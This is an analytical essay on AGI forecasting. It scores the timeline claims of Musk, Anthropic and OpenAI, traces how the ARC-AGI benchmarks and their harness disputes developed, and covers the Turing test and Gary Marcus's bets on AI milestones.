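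By January 2026 Musk had a new date. NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) quotes him telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of that year, and "no later than next year". On 31 August he wrote on X that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Three weeks later Jin (2026) reported in the Russian news article *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* that Musk expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

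| When Musk spoke | Date he named | Latest date he allowed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | 2026 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026 | 2027 |
| August and September 2026 | End of 2027 | 2028 |

None of these statements includes a probability. Suppose another forecaster gave AI of this kind a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. The fact that it didn't arrive favors that forecaster over Musk by about 2 to 1 if Musk's "probably" meant 55%, and by 9.5 to 1 if it meant 90%.

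The passage of time alone could explain the first delay, but the change in the last column is harder to excuse. "No later than 2027" implies almost no chance of a later date, yet within eight months he was allowing for 2028.

Marcus (2026) complains in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk "quietly" pushed the date back, and notes that Musk didn't respond to an offer to bet on it. The August post is one sentence long and neither mentions 2025 nor gives a reason for the new date. In Davos Musk cited the speed of progress, but he had given much the same reason in 2024, when he said that the computing hardware devoted to AI was growing tenfold every nine months or faster. His condition about electricity and hardware doesn't justify the new date either, because he never said how much of them the forecast needed.

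The August wording is easier to test than the old one. Nobody knows how to check whether a machine is "smarter than any one human", but a single digital task at which the best people still beat every AI system at the end of 2027 would prove the new claim wrong. Musk could adopt it without moving the goalposts if he first recorded the 2025 forecast as a miss.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its advice on AI policy. It avoids the term AGI and forecast "powerful AI", to which it gave four properties:

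- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines.
- It can use every interface available to a person who works at a computer.
- It can work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

In the submission, Anthropic said that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic also said without qualification in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this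 Administration", which ends in January 2029.

Anthropic can therefore answer a critic who quotes "we expect" by pointing to "could". In autumn 2025, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to settle what the company had predicted. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and infers that powerful AI should be able to carry out AI research with practically no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory in most fields, and do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

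Redwood Research put the chance of success at about 6%. If the forecast fails, the evidence will favour that figure over Anthropic's 50% by 1.9 to 1 (0.94 divided by 0.50). If it succeeds, the evidence will favour Anthropic's figure by more than 8 to 1. Someone who trusts both equally now should give Anthropic's view a 35% probability after a miss and 89% after a hit, so a hit would raise Anthropic's credibility much more than a miss would lower it. The result will be unclear if AI can do only one of the three things in July 2027.

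The figure was low mainly because powerful AI by early 2027 would require much faster progress than the measured trends. On METR's trend, by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, which is far from running a research laboratory. Redwood Research expected real work inside companies to be harder than METR's tasks, and thought AI usually takes more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating the best. It also thought powerful AI could come one to four years after AI that does all the engineering at an AI company.

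Anthropic had published almost no nearer-term predictions, so Redwood Research worked out what the company's forecast implied by compressing the AI 2027 scenario into 60% of the time. On that schedule, AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. By September it also completes 90% of engineering tasks that take a person a few weeks. Redwood Research said in advance that it would raise its estimate from 6% to perhaps 15% if AI progress was on this schedule in June.

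The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI reached the three-hour mark in April, eight months ahead of the trend. The AI 2027 team inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report on Anthropic, and Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would have to work ten times as fast to produce a speed-up that large. If both figures are right, Anthropic was at least on schedule in October. But the real tasks at OpenAI that Naam found AI could do fairly reliably take a person minutes, not weeks.

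Amodei's dates have moved later. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", and possibly considerably further. A month later, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026), he gave it a 90% chance within ten years and thought one to three years possible. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer", which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028.

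At the end of November, when the forecast's "late 2026" was nearly over, Amodei wrote that current AI was not yet capable of full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, but that this might be possible in the near future. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this from his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By his account, AI did not yet meet the first of Redwood Research's three criteria.

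In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic didn't make its 2025 forecast conditional on avoiding such delays, but it would be harsh to ignore this one altogether. A six-week delay can excuse a miss of about six weeks, which would move the deadline from July to mid-August 2027. Anthropic's pause in releasing new models doesn't excuse a miss, because the forecast was about building powerful AI, which the company could do without releasing it.

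### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made one nearer prediction in March 2025, when he said AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline was September 2025.

Redwood Research judged that autumn that the prediction had not come true, though it called the question somewhat complicated. AI probably wrote more than half of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and a larger share of single-use scripts. In February 2026 Amodei said that the 90% figure had already been reached inside Anthropic. The company later published a lower figure, saying that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its systems as of May, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

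The two figures don't have to conflict, because "more than 80%" could be 90%, and engineers throw away some code before merging it. But Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant or how to count it. If he meant only Anthropic's code, he was right, though a few months late. Many listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general, and Anthropic's internal figures can't test that claim. The second half of the prediction, which he had said only "may" happen, also looks like a miss on the merged-code measure, since a company whose AI wrote essentially everything would hardly report "more than 80%".

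Amodei's prediction had a date and a number, which is more than most company heads offer, but even if it had clearly come true, it would have been weak evidence that powerful AI was close. The share of code written by AI can approach 100% while people still do most of the work that takes time. If engineers spend 30% of their week typing code and AI takes over 90% of the typing, they save 27% of the week and work about 1.4 times as fast (1 divided by 0.73). In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 20% to 40%.

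### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The statement gives no date, though it sounds like a forecast. People can know how to build something for decades before they manage it. The claim implies that AGI requires no further big idea, but nobody can check that until someone builds AGI or gets stuck.

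In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people define it in different ways. The two Metaculus questions show that they do. But the phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" in his January claim had pointed to a particular definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman can stop using the word and still say whether OpenAI has met that description, but if he also drops the definition, nobody will be able to score the January claim.

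In October 2025 OpenAI announced two more concrete goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Redwood Research quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", and considers it unclear to what extent they were predictions. A company can sensibly aim for something it thinks has a 20% chance of happening, so missing a goal damages trust in the company less than missing a forecast would.

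When the first date arrived, OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met its research intern goal. It described the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

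Forecasters who are running out of time can postpone the date, as Musk did, or keep it and choose an easier version of the milestone. The second is harder to notice because it looks like success. It is easiest when the milestone is a job title, such as "intern". Some interns need help every afternoon and others can work alone for a week, so two people could have accepted the same goal in October 2025 and expected very different systems.

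It isn't clear that OpenAI lowered its standard, because it had never set one that outsiders could measure. Its description fits what many interns do, and real interns need supervision too. The figure for interventions is still awkward. It covers tasks that take about a day or less, while the description mentions tasks of a few days, which probably need more help. It also leaves out failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks (an invented figure) and people stepped in on 55% of the successes, the agents would have completed only 27% of the tasks alone. The announcement is loose enough that such a system could reasonably be called either an intern or a tool.

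Anthropic could meet its own date the same way. In November Amodei wrote that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". If AI outperforms the best mathematicians and programmers by early 2027, someone could declare that Nobel-level AI has arrived on time, even if every laboratory still needs its researchers. Redwood Research's criteria are useful partly because they would make that claim difficult to make.

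### What the money explains

All three companies need investors to believe their technology will soon be worth a great deal. xAI has raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, and Marcus, quoted by Outlook Business, said its talk in June of a slowdown was rhetoric ahead of that sale. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, thinks strict rules for leading companies would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

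A company head's financial motive for predicting AGI soon affects how much weight a listener should give the prediction. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he would predict AGI within two years if it really was that close, and an 80% chance that he would do so if it wasn't. Hearing the prediction then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so it should barely raise the listener's estimate, but it gives her no reason to lower it. Critics who conclude that the prediction is false because he profits from making it are therefore mistaken.

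Company heads also have mixed incentives. A near date attracts investors and recruits, but it invites regulation, and a public miss damages the speaker. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, an issue of his newsletter, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that the company profits only by promising speed.

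An outsider can't tell from an interview whether a company head is reporting what he has seen in the laboratory or helping to raise money. The motive matters less if the criteria are fixed in advance, because the forecast can then be shown wrong either way. Such criteria work best if somebody outside the company judges the result.

### Scoring the three records

On the first of the five questions, all three do badly. Musk and Anthropic used words such as "probably", "could" and "expect" instead of probabilities, and OpenAI stated a goal. Amodei did give a probability, 90% within ten years, but nobody can score it as wrong before 2036, and it doesn't show how likely he thinks 2027 is.

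Anthropic has changed its milestone less than Musk or OpenAI. In June 2026, Amodei was still using "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to mean the same kind of powerful AI. Musk changed his wording in August, and OpenAI explained what it meant by an "intern" when it announced that it had one.

It is hard to say what would have moved any of them the other way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei called continued exponential progress "not certain" in January 2026, so he at least named something that could go wrong. But when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him the next month what had changed in three years, he answered that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). That margin is reasonable for a forecast made ten years ahead, but it would cover almost any result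 for a forecast of one or two years.

The size of Amodei's revision is also unexplained. Between March 2025 and June 2026, the middle of his range moved from about the start of 2027 to about the end of that year. Part of this shift follows from powerful AI not having arrived in those fifteen months. If he had given it a 15% chance of arriving in that period and about a 2% chance for each month around his median, the median should have moved later by nearly four months. The other eight or so would need evidence of slower progress to justify them. But in September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which is a reason to move the date earlier again, towards his original one.

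All three have a forecast date still ahead: July 2027 for Anthropic (on Redwood Research's reading), the end of 2027 for Musk and March 2028 for OpenAI. Redwood Research asked readers to correct its criteria if it had misunderstood Anthropic's forecast, so Anthropic could make its date checkable by accepting those criteria or publishing its own. OpenAI could say now how long a project its automated researcher must finish, how often it must succeed and how much help it may have, and let an outside group run the test.

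## The ARC-AGI tests: a new version after each one is passed

Redwood Research had to guess what Anthropic's forecast meant before it could say how to score it. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, started instead with a test, which he published in 2019 and which no AI system could then come close to passing. AI systems have since passed it, and Chollet and his colleagues have published two harder ones. Their critics say this is moving the goalposts.

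### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two chess programs are equally strong, but one has played two hundred games and the other forty million. The one that needed two hundred is much better at learning. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

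skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising increases as a task becomes less like what the system has seen before. Chollet defined these quantities in terms of the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can calculate these lengths in general, so a practical test can only approximate the formula.

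His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. In one puzzle, each example is a pair of grids. The first has green outlines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every black area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow. The solver has to work out this rule from a handful of examples and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The rules need only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, symmetry and one object being inside another.

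In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started a competition, and later a foundation, called ARC Prize. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. The puzzles test very few of the skills this definition covers, which include everything a person can learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tying AGI to one class of puzzle risks measuring only how good a system is at those puzzles.

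Chollet's practical criterion avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any particular puzzle. In December 2024 he wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Scores on the three versions

The first version lasted five years. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of simple operations, and the best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In tests ARC Prize ran in partnership with OpenAI, o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. By September 2026, OpenAI listed a score of 98.5% for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

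ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but usually combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win.

| Version | Released | How people did | AI near the start | AI later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
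| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 64% on average on the public evaluation puzzles | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024), 98.5% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | About 4% | 95.0% (September 2026, OpenAI's own table) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two of ten people solved every game | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

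ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of a version, which is easy to misread. People could solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but not every person solved every one, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI benefits when its models look good beside people, but the gap between 48% and 100% shows that "easy for people" can mean easy for most people or possible for only a few.

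The ARC-AGI-3 score also measures efficiency, so it isn't the share of games won. For each level an AI completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more.

Soon after launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize changed which human player it compares the AI with. The ​original choice was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By the April version of the paper, it was roughly the middle player among those who had completed the level. Suppose the second-best player took 10 actions and the middle one took 14. An AI that took 14 would have scored 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The change made it easier for an AI to match people,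 and every leading model still scored below 1% at the time, so it didn't protect any claim about AI's limits.

The low scores at launch are weak evidence of how far AI is from AGI, because the designers look for tasks that AI can't yet do. How long each version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years after its launch, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most about eighteen months. GPT-6 Astra got its scores on ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after launch. These are only three cases, with no common pass mark, but they suggest that lasting tests are getting harder to devise.

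High scores may also overstate what a system has learned. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated and examines whether a system that solves a puzzle can reuse its rule in closely related problems. For example, a person who understood the green-outline rule could also spot a wrongly coloured grid.

### Statements before and after each result

In March 2026, a user posting in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* on the Future Timeline forum predicted that once AI did well on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test and would release ARC-AGI-4. In a bad case, the user wrote, this could continue for 25 years. Another user replied that Chollet had never suggested otherwise, since the idea was to keep making tests until somebody found the best one.

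The makers can show that they planned the second and third versions early. On 6 December 2024, two weeks before OpenAI announced o3's result, ARC Prize published a report that described work on a replacement for ARC-AGI-1 and the flaws in that test, including that simple brute-force programs had together solved about half of the private puzzles in 2020. The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is even clearer. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Chollet was preparing it for 2026, when o3 was scoring only 1% to 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation repeated the plan in January 2026 in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), when the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%.

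They had no such replacement ready when Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* said only that the foundation was exploring questions for the next generation of tests. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), found no official release material for a fourth version.

The other half of the reply is that the makers never said passing would amount to AGI. Chollet said this in his post about o3, and added that he had repeated it dozens of times that year. When ARC Prize launched the competition in June 2024, it said the assumption that AGI was imminent was wrong, and described beating the test as a way to find new ideas. But Chollet had made a stronger claim for the test in his 2019 paper, where he suggested that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could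 learn a wide range of human-like tasks from a few demonstrations. In December 2024 he wrote that o3 still failed at some very easy tasks. Either the 2019 claim was too strong or the puzzles were too easy to solve by other means, and he should count either one as a miss for the test.

Adding "AGI" to the test's name also encouraged people to expect it to show whether AGI had arrived. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation had described ARC-AGI-3 as such a warning. Yet the foundation says it made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Both statements can be true if a warning can be a false alarm, but few readers of the headline would have understood it that way.

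According to The Decoder, the project team wrote during the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". On this view, a system must pass the test to be AGI, but passing doesn't prove that it is. The position is consistent, but if failing would lower the probability that a system is AGI, passing must raise it, by conservation of expected evidence. Suppose someone gives a new system a 10% chance of being AGI and a 30% chance of passing, and is sure that an AGI would pass. Since a failure would lower the 10% to zero, a pass must raise it to about 33%, because 30% of 33% is the original 10%.

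How much a pass should count also depends on whether the systems that passed earlier versions turned out to be AGI. In the example, the person thinks a system that isn't AGI has about a 22% chance of passing. After seeing o3 pass ARC-AGI-1 without being AGI, she might raise that chance to 50% for the next version, and a pass would then lift her estimate only to 18%. She can reasonably give each new pass less weight, provided she revises that chance before she sees the next result.

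Chollet said in advance, according to Semafor, that any rapid improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize later called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do, but denied that Astra was AGI. This verdict fits his earlier statement. A sceptic who decided after the result that the games had never required intelligence would be an example of the AI effect.

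ARC Prize's explanation for the earlier passes is closer to what the forum user predicted. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes that leading models had been trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles similar to the private ones. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given only grids of numbers and used the right colour names for them, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or ARC. This shows that the model knew the puzzles' format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score. ARC Prize responded by making the private games unlike the public ones, which should have kept scores low if such training was the main reason for the earlier passes. The launch scores fitted that expectation, but Astra's don't fit it well unless OpenAI trained the model on many games of the same general kind, which outsiders can't check.

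In 2025 Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to show some ability to adapt to new problems. If he held the ten-year estimate in 2024, his date moved from about 2034 to 2030. Time passing without AGI would have pushed the date later, so the change must have come from evidence. Someone who only wanted to deny AI progress would be very unlikely to halve his timeline after AI passed his test. But Chollet gave round numbers without probabilities, so his forecast is hard to score.

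### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores what it has done and may give it tools. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the one ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

In the Standard harness, a model can see past moves and keep notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and summarizes long conversations. The choice of harness affected the score more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none".

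OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness five weeks before Astra's result. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers compared the harness to making a player work out the game afresh after every move. Once a game's history grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well. When they turned on the two memory settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, an earlier model's score on the public games nearly tripled:

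| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The higher figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, and ARC Prize doesn't normally verify self-reported scores. If the figure is right, Astra's 99.9% in the right harness doesn't show that it is far ahead of older models. Astra's 62.7% is better evidence of that, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under the same conditions. Many outlets compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, including TNW, which later published a correction.

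OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because the people who played the games could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, and a model that can't is taking a different test. The memory settings are also general features that any customer can use, and they contain no hints about the games. But OpenAI objected after its own model had done badly, and ARC Prize had already announced in the spring that official scores would use no harness beyond a minimal interface. ARC Prize had a good reason for that rule. The person who wrote a harness for certain public games had in effect solved one of them for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score rose from 0% to 97.1% on that game and stayed at 0% on another.

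ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them clearly, which is fair to readers but doesn't settle which score counts as passing. If two people had bet in March 2026 on whether any model would reach 90% by the end of the year, each could now claim to have won. To prevent this, they would have needed to agree on the harness, the tools, the set of games and the spending limit, as well as the test.

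They would also have needed to agree on what "efficient" means, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions. In the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. So Astra can learn from fewer moves than people do while costing far more, and Chollet's definition doesn't settle which comparison matters.

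### How long a failed search would have to last

Under Chollet's practical criterion, AGI hasn't arrived as long as test designers can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so releasing a harder test is part of applying the criterion. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". The criterion has stayed the same since December 2024, but Chollet published it in the same post as o3's result, so it isn't evidence of what he would have accepted before then.

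The criterion can be satisfied, but only if people look for such tasks and fail to find any. A failed search never proves that there is nothing to find, so the makers can always ask for more time. Bayes' rule shows how much time they could reasonably ask for. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that such tasks still exist for the best current system, and wants to search until the chance falls to 5%. The time needed depends on how likely the designers are to find one in any given month if there are any:

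| Monthly chance of finding such tasks, if they exist | Length of failed search needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6 years and 2 months |
| 10% | 3 years |
| 20% | 17 months |

Two months without a new version after Astra's result would lower the 70% only to about 60%, even on the most favourable row. ARC-AGI-3 took eight months to go from preview to release, so a short wait may mean only that the designers are still building. They could speed this up by publishing single tasks as they find them and paying outsiders for more. A large prize that nobody claimed for a year and a half would be much stronger evidence than a small team's silence over the same period.

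They would also have to define "easy for people" and "hard for AI". The first might mean that at least eight of ten untrained adults succeed within an hour, and the second that the best system, in any general-purpose harness, succeeds less than a fifth of the time. Without such limits, a sceptic could prolong the search by pointing to some odd visual trick that AI fails at, even if AI were doing everyone's office work. The time limit also matters, because ordinary people routinely learn new jobs over several months. ARC Prize designs its games to take about twenty minutes at most, and no collection of short games can show whether AI can learn a job that way.

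New AI models complicate the search further. If designers find a task in March that every system fails, and a new model solves it in May, they were right in March but would have to start again. A sensible rule would restart the clock only when somebody finds a task that the newest model fails.

The fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, will show whether the makers keep to their own criterion. ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Ordinary people improvise all the time, but very few could improve a language model or make a scientific discovery. If the new test requires something most untrained adults can't do, an AI system's failure won't count against AGI under the December 2024 criterion, and the makers will have moved the goalposts. They can rule this out by testing the tasks on ordinary people first, as they did for the last two versions,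 and by publishing the average person's score next to the 100%.

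## Critics' definitions of AGI and the bets they made

ARC Prize builds a harder test when AI does well on one of its existing ones. Other critics see a machine do something that people had thought required intelligence, and conclude that the task never required it. AI researchers call this second response the AI effect and have complained about it since the 1970s.

### The AI effect and computer chess

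Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early history of AI, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said that this wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Some critics are evasive, as the complaint says, but people can also learn from a machine's success that a task needs less intelligence than they had supposed. Multiplying large numbers in one's head once seemed to take unusual intelligence, yet it isn't evasive to deny that a pocket calculator is intelligent. To tell evasion from learning, one has to check what the critic said before the machine succeeded and whether the critic admits having been wrong.

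In 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a skilful chess program would force people either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

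Deep Blue, which examined up to 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess, proved Hofstadter wrong. When it won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He had made a definite claim and gave it up in public for a reason anyone could check. A critic who had agreed with him in 1979 and said in 1997 that chess was obviously just calculation would have been moving the goalposts.

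### What passing the Turing test shows

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think, which he found too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He never called this a pass mark for intelligence, though many people remember it as one. On BBC radio in 1952, he guessed that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred.

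Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a five-minute version of the Turing test in 2025. Nearly 300 people, some of them students and the rest paid participants recruited online, took turns as judges and human contestants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which one they believed was human. Jones and Bergen told some of the systems to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

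| System | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the 50% expected from random guessing, so it seemed more human to them than the actual humans did. In the top four results, judges were right less than 70% of the time, which meets the figure in Turing's 1950 forecast about 25 years late. His 1952 forecast is still unresolved.

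The other results show that a five-minute test can establish little. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, came within seven points of Turing's figure. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it played a character, although its abilities hadn't changed. A critic can therefore accept the experiment and still deny that it is strong evidence of general intelligence.

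At least one critic had taken that position more than a decade earlier. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooling a third of the judges. Gary Marcus responded that year in *The New Yorker* by proposing a test he thought would be harder to fake, in which a machine would watch a film and answer questions about it.

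### The two lists of tasks that Marcus bet on

Eight years later Marcus made the film test part of a bet. Musk had said he expected AGI by 2029, and in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus (2022) offered to bet him $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by then. Marcus defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence roughly as resourceful and reliable as a person's, or more so. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped bring the term into use, said he was happy with that definition. Other sceptics added money, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but Musk didn't take it up.

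Marcus found an opponent at the end of 2024 in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The two lists share four tasks:

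| Task | 2022 offer | 2024 bet | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain the characters' motives | Yes | Yes, and know when to laugh | No accepted demonstration |
| Do the same for a new novel | Yes | Yes | No accepted demonstration |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Yes | AI writes long programs, but "bug-free" is open to dispute |
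| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Yes | Yes, softened | Strong, though not on the agreed test |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No | No accepted demonstration |
| Write obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, inventing nothing | No | Yes | No accepted demonstration |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes | Strong on small puzzle games |
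| Write persuasive legal briefs, inventing no cases | No | Yes | Invented cases still reach the courts |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | Yes | No accepted demonstration |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | Yes | No accepted demonstration |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | No | Yes | Strong in mathematics, which may not count |

The 2024 list is harder. An AI that did everything on it except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would score seven, one short of passing, so it has to do at least one thing that very few people can. A reader commented under the post that any of those three would show much more than AGI, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

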